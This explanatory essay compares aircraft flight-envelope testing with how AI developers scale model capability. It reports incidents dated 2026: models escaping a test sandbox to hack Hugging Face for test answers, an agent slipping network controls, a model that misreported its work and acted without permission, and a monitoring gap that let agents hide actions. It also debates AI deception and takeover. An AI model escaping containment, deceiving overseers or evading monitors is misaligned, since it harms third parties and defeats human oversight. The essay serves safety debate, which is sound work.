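The flights were part of the Air Combat Evolution programme, which ended with a dogfight between the software and a human pilot in September 2023. Gray says the trips protected the aircraft very well, and that every test point was rated "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than an ordinary F-16 flight. His judgement is useful because he was aboard, but it is not a measured failure rate. The low rating is evidence about the safety trips and the safety pilot rather than the software. Valpiani says the X-62A can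 test immature software that may fly poorly without putting the crew at real risk.

The school therefore had to examine the software's behaviour separately. Testers checked whether it followed the Air Force's rules for human pilots, first in simulation and then in flight. Software could stay inside all of the aircraft's limits and still fly towards another aircraft in a way forbidden to human pilots.

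The safety trips could work because pilots had flown the F-16 for decades, and engineers knew its limits. The X-59's team had no such record when Larson first took off. Any automatic limits would have depended on the same predictions that the flights were meant to test.

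## 2019 to 2026: how AI developers raise capability in steps and what they check

Developers of large language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word of a text, have no record like the F-16's from which to learn a new model's limits. They train the model, test what it can do, and decide who may use it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have each published rules for these decisions.

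Developers can proceed in steps during training or during release. Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows, where the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards the attempts that score well. The company can then give the finished model to a few people before everyone else. This staged release limits how many people a problem can reach but does not change what the model can do.

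### GPT-2 and iterative deployment

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. That version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters first, then 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November.

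Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse, and by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of it. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the models' text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

OpenAI had trained all four versions of GPT-2 before it published the smallest, so the staged release increased the public's exposure step by step, but not the technology's capability. OpenAI published no forecast of the credibility scores and did not say what level of misuse would make it stop. The quiet nine months were reassuring, but there was no published prediction to compare them with.

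OpenAI later called this approach iterative deployment, which means releasing successively more capable systems and using what it learns from each to handle the next. In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it argued that gradual releases give people and institutions time to adapt and let the company learn from mistakes while the stakes are low. It also said developers might at some point need an independent review before training new systems. In another statement that year, it acknowledged that it could not predict every way people would use or abuse its products, so public use was meant to reveal surprises rather than check a forecast.

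### What developers can forecast

During pre-training, engineers track the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. If the model gives the correct word a probability of one half, the loss on that word is 1 bit, and if it gives one quarter, the loss is 2 bits. The average loss falls smoothly as developers use more compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training.

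OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast that used this regularity. Engineers trained small models in the same way as GPT-4 and fitted a curve to their losses:

L = aC^(−b) + c

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and a, b and c are constants that the engineers fit. In an invented example, three small models use 1/10,000, 1/1,000 and 1/100 of the large model's compute and have losses of 1.81, 1.60 and 1.43 bits per word. The curve through those points gives a loss of about 1.18 for the large model.

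OpenAI used smaller models to forecast GPT-4's final loss on a body of code kept out of training. The measured loss matched the forecast closely, even though some of the smaller models had used 10,000 times less compute. Before GPT-4's training ended, OpenAI also recorded a forecast of how well it would do on a set of short programming problems.

Other abilities did not follow such a curve. In one test, a model is told that a foolish bet paid off and must judge whether the bet was wise. Larger models had been doing worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI concluded that some capabilities were still hard to predict.

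Performance on long tasks is especially hard to forecast because small gains in reliability compound. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it finishes the task about 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 8% of the time, and at 99%, 61% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and a model can correct its mistakes, but the example shows how steady progress on each step can take a model from almost always failing a task to completing it more often than not. The abilities that worry developers most, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help, involve many steps.

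One way round this is to forecast how long a task models will be able to finish. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does this for cybersecurity, measuring a task's length by the time a human expert would need. In early 2026 it estimated how quickly that length was doubling. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that newer models had substantially exceeded the trend.

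Suppose the best model can finish two-hour tasks and that length doubles every five months. The forecast for five months later is then four hours. If the next model exceeds the trend and manages 16 hours, that is 15 months of expected progress in five. AISI's trend was more useful than a general expectation of fast progress because a measurement could contradict it. But AISI only tests models and cannot stop a company from training the next one.

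Chief executive Sam Altman said in August 2026 that OpenAI's models had also advanced faster than the company expected, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, which relies on another outlet's account of an interview with Time. In that account, he did not say how fast the company had expected them to advance.

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) assume that capability will not jump suddenly as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. Their plan depends on this, because they want to test safeguards on one generation of models before building a much more capable one. The assumption does not imply steady progress from month to month, since AI could speed up the research itself, so AISI's result does not refute it. Testing the assumption would require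 forecasting a dangerous ability from the inputs and then measuring that ability.

### Capability thresholds

Developers have mostly based their rules on capability thresholds rather than forecasts. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said that stronger safeguards are required. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing organisation METR, compares the policies of 12 companies. Most of the companies set such thresholds and use test results to decide whether a model has crossed one.

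The early policies also set how far training could go between tests. OpenAI's 2023 framework required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as the amount of computation. Anthropic's 2023 policy set the interval at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for a sixfold one. Over a hundredfold increase, these intervals would give six, three and two tests respectively.

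A threshold sets how a company should respond to a test result, but it doesn't predict the result. A model could improve twice as much as its developers thought likely and still be below the threshold, and the rules would not require anyone to pause and find out why.

OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework, which has two levels, High and Critical, is still the basis of its risk management. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

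Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels, it reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough. For some levels, the review also covers large-scale use inside the company.

Anthropic's original policy made the firmest commitment to stop, promising to pause training if a model's abilities grew beyond the company's capacity to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a developer that paused alone could leave less careful ones in front. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant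 lead over a competitor. Its decision to pause therefore depends on its rivals' progress as well as its own test results.

### July and August 2026: the first pauses

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained for long tasks and given to a limited number of employees. It reported that this use revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. The staged release worked as intended, but the case also shows that a model could pass the existing tests and still behave in unanticipated ways.

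The same month, OpenAI disclosed a more serious failure. During a cybersecurity test, two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already publicly available. Some safety experts told Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026) that the models might already have reached the level at which OpenAI's own policy required a pause, though OpenAI did not classify either as Critical.

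Other developers found similar incidents when they looked. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta hacked outside companies during tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. If each case involved one run, that is about one run in 47,000, and a check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including one. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

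OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models on research-cluster tasks that let them execute code or reach the internet. On 7 August it concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in RL training of its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run remained on hold. In the announcement, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, but did not identify who made the decision.

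OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers and expand its monitoring. The monitoring software inspects the model's internal activity for each word or part of a word it produces, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated checkers. For the most serious alerts, the system calls the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors.

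In mid-August Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. *Path to Astra* (2026), which it published on 1 September, explains why it classified Astra as Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its ability. Engineers also worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Human experts then found that Astra could turn unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system into working attacks.

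The August warning was a kind of forecast, and later tests confirmed it. But OpenAI compared Astra's scores with those of the previous model, Sol, and did not report what scores it had expected. The comparison shows that Astra was much more capable than Sol, but not whether it was more capable than OpenAI had predicted.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave as the July models had. Engineers gave the models very hard tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI did not publish the number of tests. By the 3/N rule, even zero in 100 tests would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 3%. The engineers had also modelled the test on a known incident.

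### Safety cases and the September pause

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

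OpenAI had written such a case for an RL run, assuming that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. On 20 September an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the training was already penalising this behaviour.

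The first assumption was therefore false, and the second was only partly true. Monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but staff were confused about whether to stop the run and stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. The August rules had allowed 30 minutes for the most serious alerts.

OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. It also paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences to look for other gaps. The wider pause made sense because the other runs could have relied on the same network controls.

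On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that a safety case for an AI model could yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

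The guidelines cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which the training run may not proceed. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. The guidelines apply only to RL training, not to the use of a finished model.

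A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would review each safety case. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that each would have a veto. The managers responsible for the run would also be accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. That rule alone might not have helped on 20 September, when a reviewer acknowledged the alert but the run continued.

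The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but found gaps in them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, on his blog thezvi, he argues that an escape attempt should count as an incident even if the safeguards block it. This would give developers more warning, because blocked attempts are likely to be more common than successful ones. He would also give a veto to people outside senior management, including the board.

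### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. This decision was separate from the pause, which concerned a different model. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

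On 1 September OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best followed its makers' intentions. The next version did not keep that improvement, so Astra's good results were poor evidence about its successor. The tests compared the new model with a stated reference, which was the previous model's behaviour rather than a prediction, and OpenAI acted on the difference. The company hoped to keep the underlying model and train it further. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

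### From October to December

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had first set teams of AI agents to try to escape from their restricted environments, and had fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, described a review they had carried out earlier in the year, which found several weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

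By November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before public release. During research it relies mainly on containment because it cannot yet be confident how a model will behave, and it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. As a model gains wider access, safety depends more on its behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says an internal safety advisory group may review these decisions and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

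In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but on 30 November it said it would move pre-training of its next model from November to January and pause the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, emphasised that no safety incident had caused the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones, as a precaution against AI improving itself without human control. OpenAI had argued in September that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until they could do it safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

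Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, while smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Neither the date nor that condition is a measurable criterion for starting the run. Amodei also proposed that US law require a risk assessment before each training run and let a regulator block the release of a model that proves too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

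A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should be allowed to exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit. The test for the first limit would centre on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, which OpenAI has found harder as models become more capable.

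OpenAI wants to base the limits mainly on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, when the loss is measured in bits. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Developers can already forecast perplexity from smaller models, so they could estimate before a training run whether the new model would cross a limit.

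InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published the perplexity of its models over time, but outsiders cannot check the figures because it calculated them with internal code.

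## Whether raising AI capability can be made like envelope expansion

OpenAI's proposed perplexity limits would work somewhat like an aircraft's speed limits. Michael O'Connor, a former US Air Force flight test engineer, had suggested borrowing ideas from aviation three years earlier, in *The Right Stuff for AI* (2023).

Testers start in what he calls the "heart of the envelope" and work outwards. He proposes that AI developers also define an envelope, covering where people may use a system and how it may behave. Software limiters would keep the system within it or at least alert the operator, and developers would retest the limits as the AI and its surroundings changed.

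O'Connor acknowledges that an AI's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's, that it may keep changing if the system keeps learning, and that the same input can produce different outputs. He doesn't know whether these difficulties come from the nature of AI, a lack of good instruments, or aviation's head start of several decades. He is optimistic mainly because testing has taught doctors a good deal about the human body, which is also very complex.

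A committee of the National Academies concluded in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) that Air Force test procedures that had worked for most weapon systems for 70 years fail with AI. Those procedures finish testing the design before testing it in realistic operations, but an AI model needs retraining and retesting when it meets conditions missing from its training data. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that small changes in input can alter a model's output, which makes it hard to generalise from particular tests. The committee and the department both want testing to start earlier and continue after release.

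O'Connor's envelope is mainly a set of conditions for using an AI. An older dispute is whether developers can safely make the AI itself more capable in steps.

### The case for learning from each system

The researcher Paul Christiano holds that experiments on weaker systems can teach developers what they need to know about stronger ones. He argues that if researchers can set up alignment problems as learning problems, then which of them are hard, and how hard, is "an empirical question" (quoted in Yudkowsky's 2016 reply to him).

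OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* similarly argues that the way to make the next AI system safe is to learn from the current one. The company once expected advanced AI to arrive at a single moment, which people could only practise for, and it withheld GPT-2 for that reason. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, defended this view in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* on the forum LessWrong in 2025. He imagines a sequence of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and each trusted with more. Developers would then have to generalise from the first n problems to the next one, but never directly from a model that gives away a drug recipe to one that takes over the world.

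Barak argues that disaster could arrive without warning only if models that still fail at many tasks succeeded every time at hiding their aims, wanted nothing short of taking over, and were willing to wait for a later generation to do it. He thinks this very unlikely. He doesn't predict that developers will succeed, but he expects that if they fail, they will fail many times, with the damage growing each time.

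### The case that the last step is different

Eliezer Yudkowsky is co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Nate Soares is its president, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In their book of that name, published in September 2025, they divide AI development into two periods. In the first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. In the second, a superintelligence must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed.

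Developers do their testing Before, but their methods have to work After. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to the book, compares this to choosing a co-worker, Bob, as dictator of a country. Making him mock dictator of a town first is a poor test, because the townspeople can still stop him, whereas as a real dictator he could order the army to intimidate parliament.

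Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get things right the first time in conditions they could not test. Designers of space probes have done it, but they had strong theories to predict what would happen. Even a strong theory can fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics had worked for centuries, and one of the few signs of trouble was that Mercury's orbit turned only 43 seconds of arc per century faster than it predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares ask how a regulator could have refused permission for a spacecraft to fly near the speed of light on such slight evidence, though refusing would have been correct.

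Soares had made a related argument in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. Research that helps people direct AI probably also helps them make it more powerful, and officials would find it very hard to tell real solutions from false ones. Developers would also have to base at least some parts of the design on a theory of how the AI thinks, and that theory would have to work on the first high-stakes attempt.

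Gradual progress doesn't remove this problem, in their view, because at some point people can no longer learn from failure. Barak replies that the last safe system and the first dangerous one may be so alike that lessons from the safe one still apply to the dangerous one.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether there has to be such a point. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, he ties it to the first time that AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. If people kept power divided so that no AI or group of AIs ever reached that position, there would be no critical try in his sense.

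Asterisk's review of the book, *More Was Possible*, traces its central story to writing from 2005 to 2008, before today's systems existed. An old argument can still be right, but those who make it should be able to explain how evidence from current models has affected it.

### Predictions

Engineers can forecast the load on a wing at 3 g from the load at 2 g because they know how lift works. AI developers can forecast a model's loss from a fitted curve, but specific abilities are harder to forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes earlier work in which compute predicted the overall score on a large collection of tasks but not the scores on individual tasks.

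*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes part of the difficulty to how the probabilities of wrong answers change in multiple-choice tests. Suppose that across three model sizes, the probability of the right answer rises from 10% to 20% to 30%, while that of the most likely wrong answer rises from 12% to 24% to 26%. The first two models get the question wrong and the third gets it right, so the score jumps suddenly even though both probabilities changed gradually.

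Developers could also try to predict harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a formula for uplift, which is how much a model adds to a person's ability to do something harmful:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

B₁, B₂ and so on are the model's scores on public benchmarks. Researchers find the weights, β, from trials in which people used older models. They would then run a new human trial, which can take months, only as a spot check or when the forecast passed a set threshold. This is close to a predict-test-validate cycle. Its weakness is that once models score 100% on a benchmark, further improvement no longer changes that benchmark's contribution to the forecast.

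Flight testers don't always have a theory either. In 1935, Junkers engineers extended a curve through their own measurements, and AI developers could publish forecasts made the same way. But these curves would predict only a model's abilities, and Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about what it will try to do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) suggests that a rigorous theory of how neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, generalise from examples might allow extrapolation beyond the tested conditions. Without such a theory, a million safe miles by a self-driving car are evidence only about the kind of driving it did.

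### A quantity to raise in small amounts

A pilot can fly 10 knots faster, and engineers can estimate from the change in dynamic pressure how much the air loads will grow. AI developers can also take small steps, because they can save a model at many points during training. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, mentions a family of 16 research models with 154 saved versions each.

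Under that proposal, developers would estimate the abilities of future versions and have safeguards that could handle somewhat greater abilities. This "safety buffer" resembles the 15% speed margin against flutter. If developers also had to stop whenever a version exceeded its estimate, that rule would be a continuation criterion.

Raising AI capability this way is difficult because nobody knows what 10% more compute does to a model's ability to break into computers. A model can also become more capable without further work by its developer. A commenter on *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* points out that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist when the company releases it, because other people later train it further for particular tasks and write software that helps it use tools. It is as if airlines could fit larger engines after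 certification. Developers can test with the best tools they have and retest when better ones appear, but if they publish a model's parameters, they no longer control what people add to it.

### Warning signs

Damping usually falls before flutter begins, although flutter can also start abruptly with little warning. AI developers look for precursor capabilities, which are weaker abilities they expect to appear before a dangerous one. If they find none in a test, they assume they can safely go on to the next test.

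*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes how testing for a precursor ability can fail to warn developers of a dangerous one. Suppose developers test at the starting compute and again each time compute has grown fourfold. If the precursor appears at twice the starting compute and the dangerous ability at 3.5 times, they will find neither at the first test and both at the second. Testing more often would fix that, but developers cannot be sure that the precursor will come first.

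Yudkowsky and Soares add that a measurement is little use to people who don't know which readings are dangerous. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they give the example of OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a carbon-fibre submersible with hull sensors meant to warn of failure. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in strain. The company made several more dives without trouble before the hull imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

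A mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls would have helped, but theory doesn't prevent every mistake. Gulfstream's engineers understood stalls far better than anyone understands AI, and they still explained away two warnings. A rule about unexplained results could have caught their mistake, and AI developers could adopt such a rule without waiting for a theory of AI.

### A test subject that may hold back

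A wing flutters under the same conditions whether or not engineers are watching, but an AI system that can tell tests from real use may behave well only when someone is checking. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI systems are starting to tell the difference.

A participant in the discussion with Barak imagined an AI whose own estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try to take over only once the estimate reaches 23%. The company would see 22 days of good behaviour and then an attempt. The estimate rises smoothly but the behaviour changes all at once, much as an aircraft can recover from several stalls and then lock into a deep stall on the next.

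If the company could fool the AI into overestimating its chance of success by five percentage points, the AI would act on day 18, when its true chance was 18%. This is like the margin that test pilots add when they fly beyond the service speed limit. But the company would have to accept an 18% chance of disaster to get its result, and the participant didn't know how the company would then correct the AI.

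Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point with two levels of ability. Below level X, an AI hiding its aims slips up often enough for people to study it. At the much higher level Y, AI systems could take over. Between X and Y, researchers could not recognise such an AI to study it, yet their methods would have to work all the way to Y. Greenblatt thinks people will probably be able to study such AIs in advance, but the work could easily go badly, especially if rushed.

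Barak answers that many copies of a model run at once, so some would probably be caught. If each of 5,000 copies had a one in 1,000 chance of being caught, the chance that all of them went unnoticed would be under 1%. This assumes that the copies are caught independently of one another. Copies of one model have the same parameters, so they may all hide equally well, just as two flight computers running the same software can make the same mistake.

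### Returning to a safe condition, and who gets hurt

A pilot who sees the damping fall can slow down, and the aircraft usually becomes stable again. AI developers have one advantage over flight testers in that they can restore an earlier model exactly, whereas an overloaded wing may stay bent. They also use earlier models as a reference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes checks on whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than one that a developer had already judged safe enough to release.

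Restoring the old model does not undo what the new one did. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their own test, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, and the damage fell on people who had no part in the test. A flight-test crash can also kill people on the ground, but testers limit that risk by flying over empty land. Developers can similarly isolate their tests better, as OpenAI did after the break-in.

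Yudkowsky and Soares argue that better isolation isn't enough, because a failure After would leave nobody to restore anything. A participant in the Barak discussion described the situation as a repeated game that people can lose only once. If each new generation of AI carried a 1% risk of an irrecoverable failure, the total risk over 20 generations would be about 18%. Keeping the total under 1% would require a risk of about 0.05% per generation. By the 3/N rule, demonstrating that through testing alone would take about 6,000 clean trials per generation in realistic conditions. If the possible failures were smaller and recoverable, as Barak expects the early ones to be, developers could accept much weaker evidence.

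### Someone who can stop the test

Anyone in a flight-test crew may stop a test, and for a certified airliner a regulator outside the company makes the final decision. AI companies' policies include conditions for halting, but the companies mostly judge for themselves whether those conditions are met. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the "ultimate determination". They had to tell the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but the quoted passages don't require either to agree.

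Outside testers have even less power. They depend on companies to give them access voluntarily and "have to stay on their good side", as one person told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* (2026), a forum post, reports that they typically get days of access rather than months.

This is the easiest part of the comparison to change, because a law could give reviewers time, access and a veto without any advance in the science. But reviewers also need evidence to judge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* argues that developers can already write safety cases, but will probably need research breakthroughs to make convincing ones for much more capable systems. Even an established regulator can approve a design it doesn't understand, as happened with the 737 MAX. Authority inside a company can also be weak. OceanGate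 fired its director of marine operations after he refused to authorise crewed tests until someone had scanned the hull for flaws.

### What evidence could settle the dispute

Barak accepts that AI systems built deeply into the world's infrastructure could cause damage as severe as human extinction if they all turned malicious at once. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people can test and observe weaker systems. The two sides disagree about how much people can learn from those observations about a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

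This partly depends on whether alignment methods keep working as models scale up. Barak doesn't believe that a method can work one day and fail completely after one more 16-hour training run. A critic replied by citing rumours that many techniques for raising capability work less well at large scale than at small scale, but wasn't sure that anyone had studied this properly. Developers could gather evidence by forecasting, before training each larger model, how often it will deceive users or exceed its permissions, and then publishing the result. A long run of accurate forecasts would favour Barak, while a method that worked for several generations and then failed abruptly would favour Yudkowsky and Soares, even if the failure did no harm. GPT-6.1 Astra was a mild setback of this kind because it was less honest than its predecessor, but OpenAI's staff caught the problem before release, as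 Barak would expect.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, offered a more specific test in the same discussion. He would be more hopeful if he expected repeated incidents in which an AI schemed against the company that made it, took over a data centre or won the company leaders' trust, and was caught before any AI could succeed, but he didn't expect them. The break-ins of 2026 were serious, visible and not fatal, which fits Barak's forecast of growing failures. But the models at Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test rather than seize control, so that case doesn't meet Kokotajlo's condition.

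Kokotajlo also thinks that tests catch some kinds of misalignment and not others, so each model may look better than the last while the undetected kinds get worse. Blind trials could measure this. One team would train a model to hide a fault, and another would look for it without being told what it was or whether there was one. Good test results would mean more if the searchers still found faults reliably as models became more capable, but if their success rate fell, Greenblatt's gap between X and Y would look wider.

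The time between steps matters as well. Barak expects capability to keep to its recent trend. Kokotajlo also expects fairly continuous progress, but fast enough to leave few chances to learn. A useful measurement would compare the time developers take to understand a failure and confirm the fix with the interval between models. If the next model regularly arrives before the fix is confirmed, keeping the steps small helps little.

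In 2016 Yudkowsky worried that his disagreement with Christiano might not be testable before mistakes became fatal. Some of it has since been tested. In late 2021 the two discussed new results as evidence about whether progress was gradual or abrupt. Yudkowsky counted one result as an "iota of evidence" for Christiano. Another was EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games, which he thought would contradict Christiano's view if the reports were true.

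One of Barak's critics wanted developers to show now, before anyone builds more capable models, that current ones almost never fail safety tests within their ability. Another warned that researchers who try to drive a failure rate to zero will count every fall in the rate as progress, even if the models have only become better at hiding their failures. Developers could reduce that risk by keeping some tests out of training and letting outsiders write and run them.
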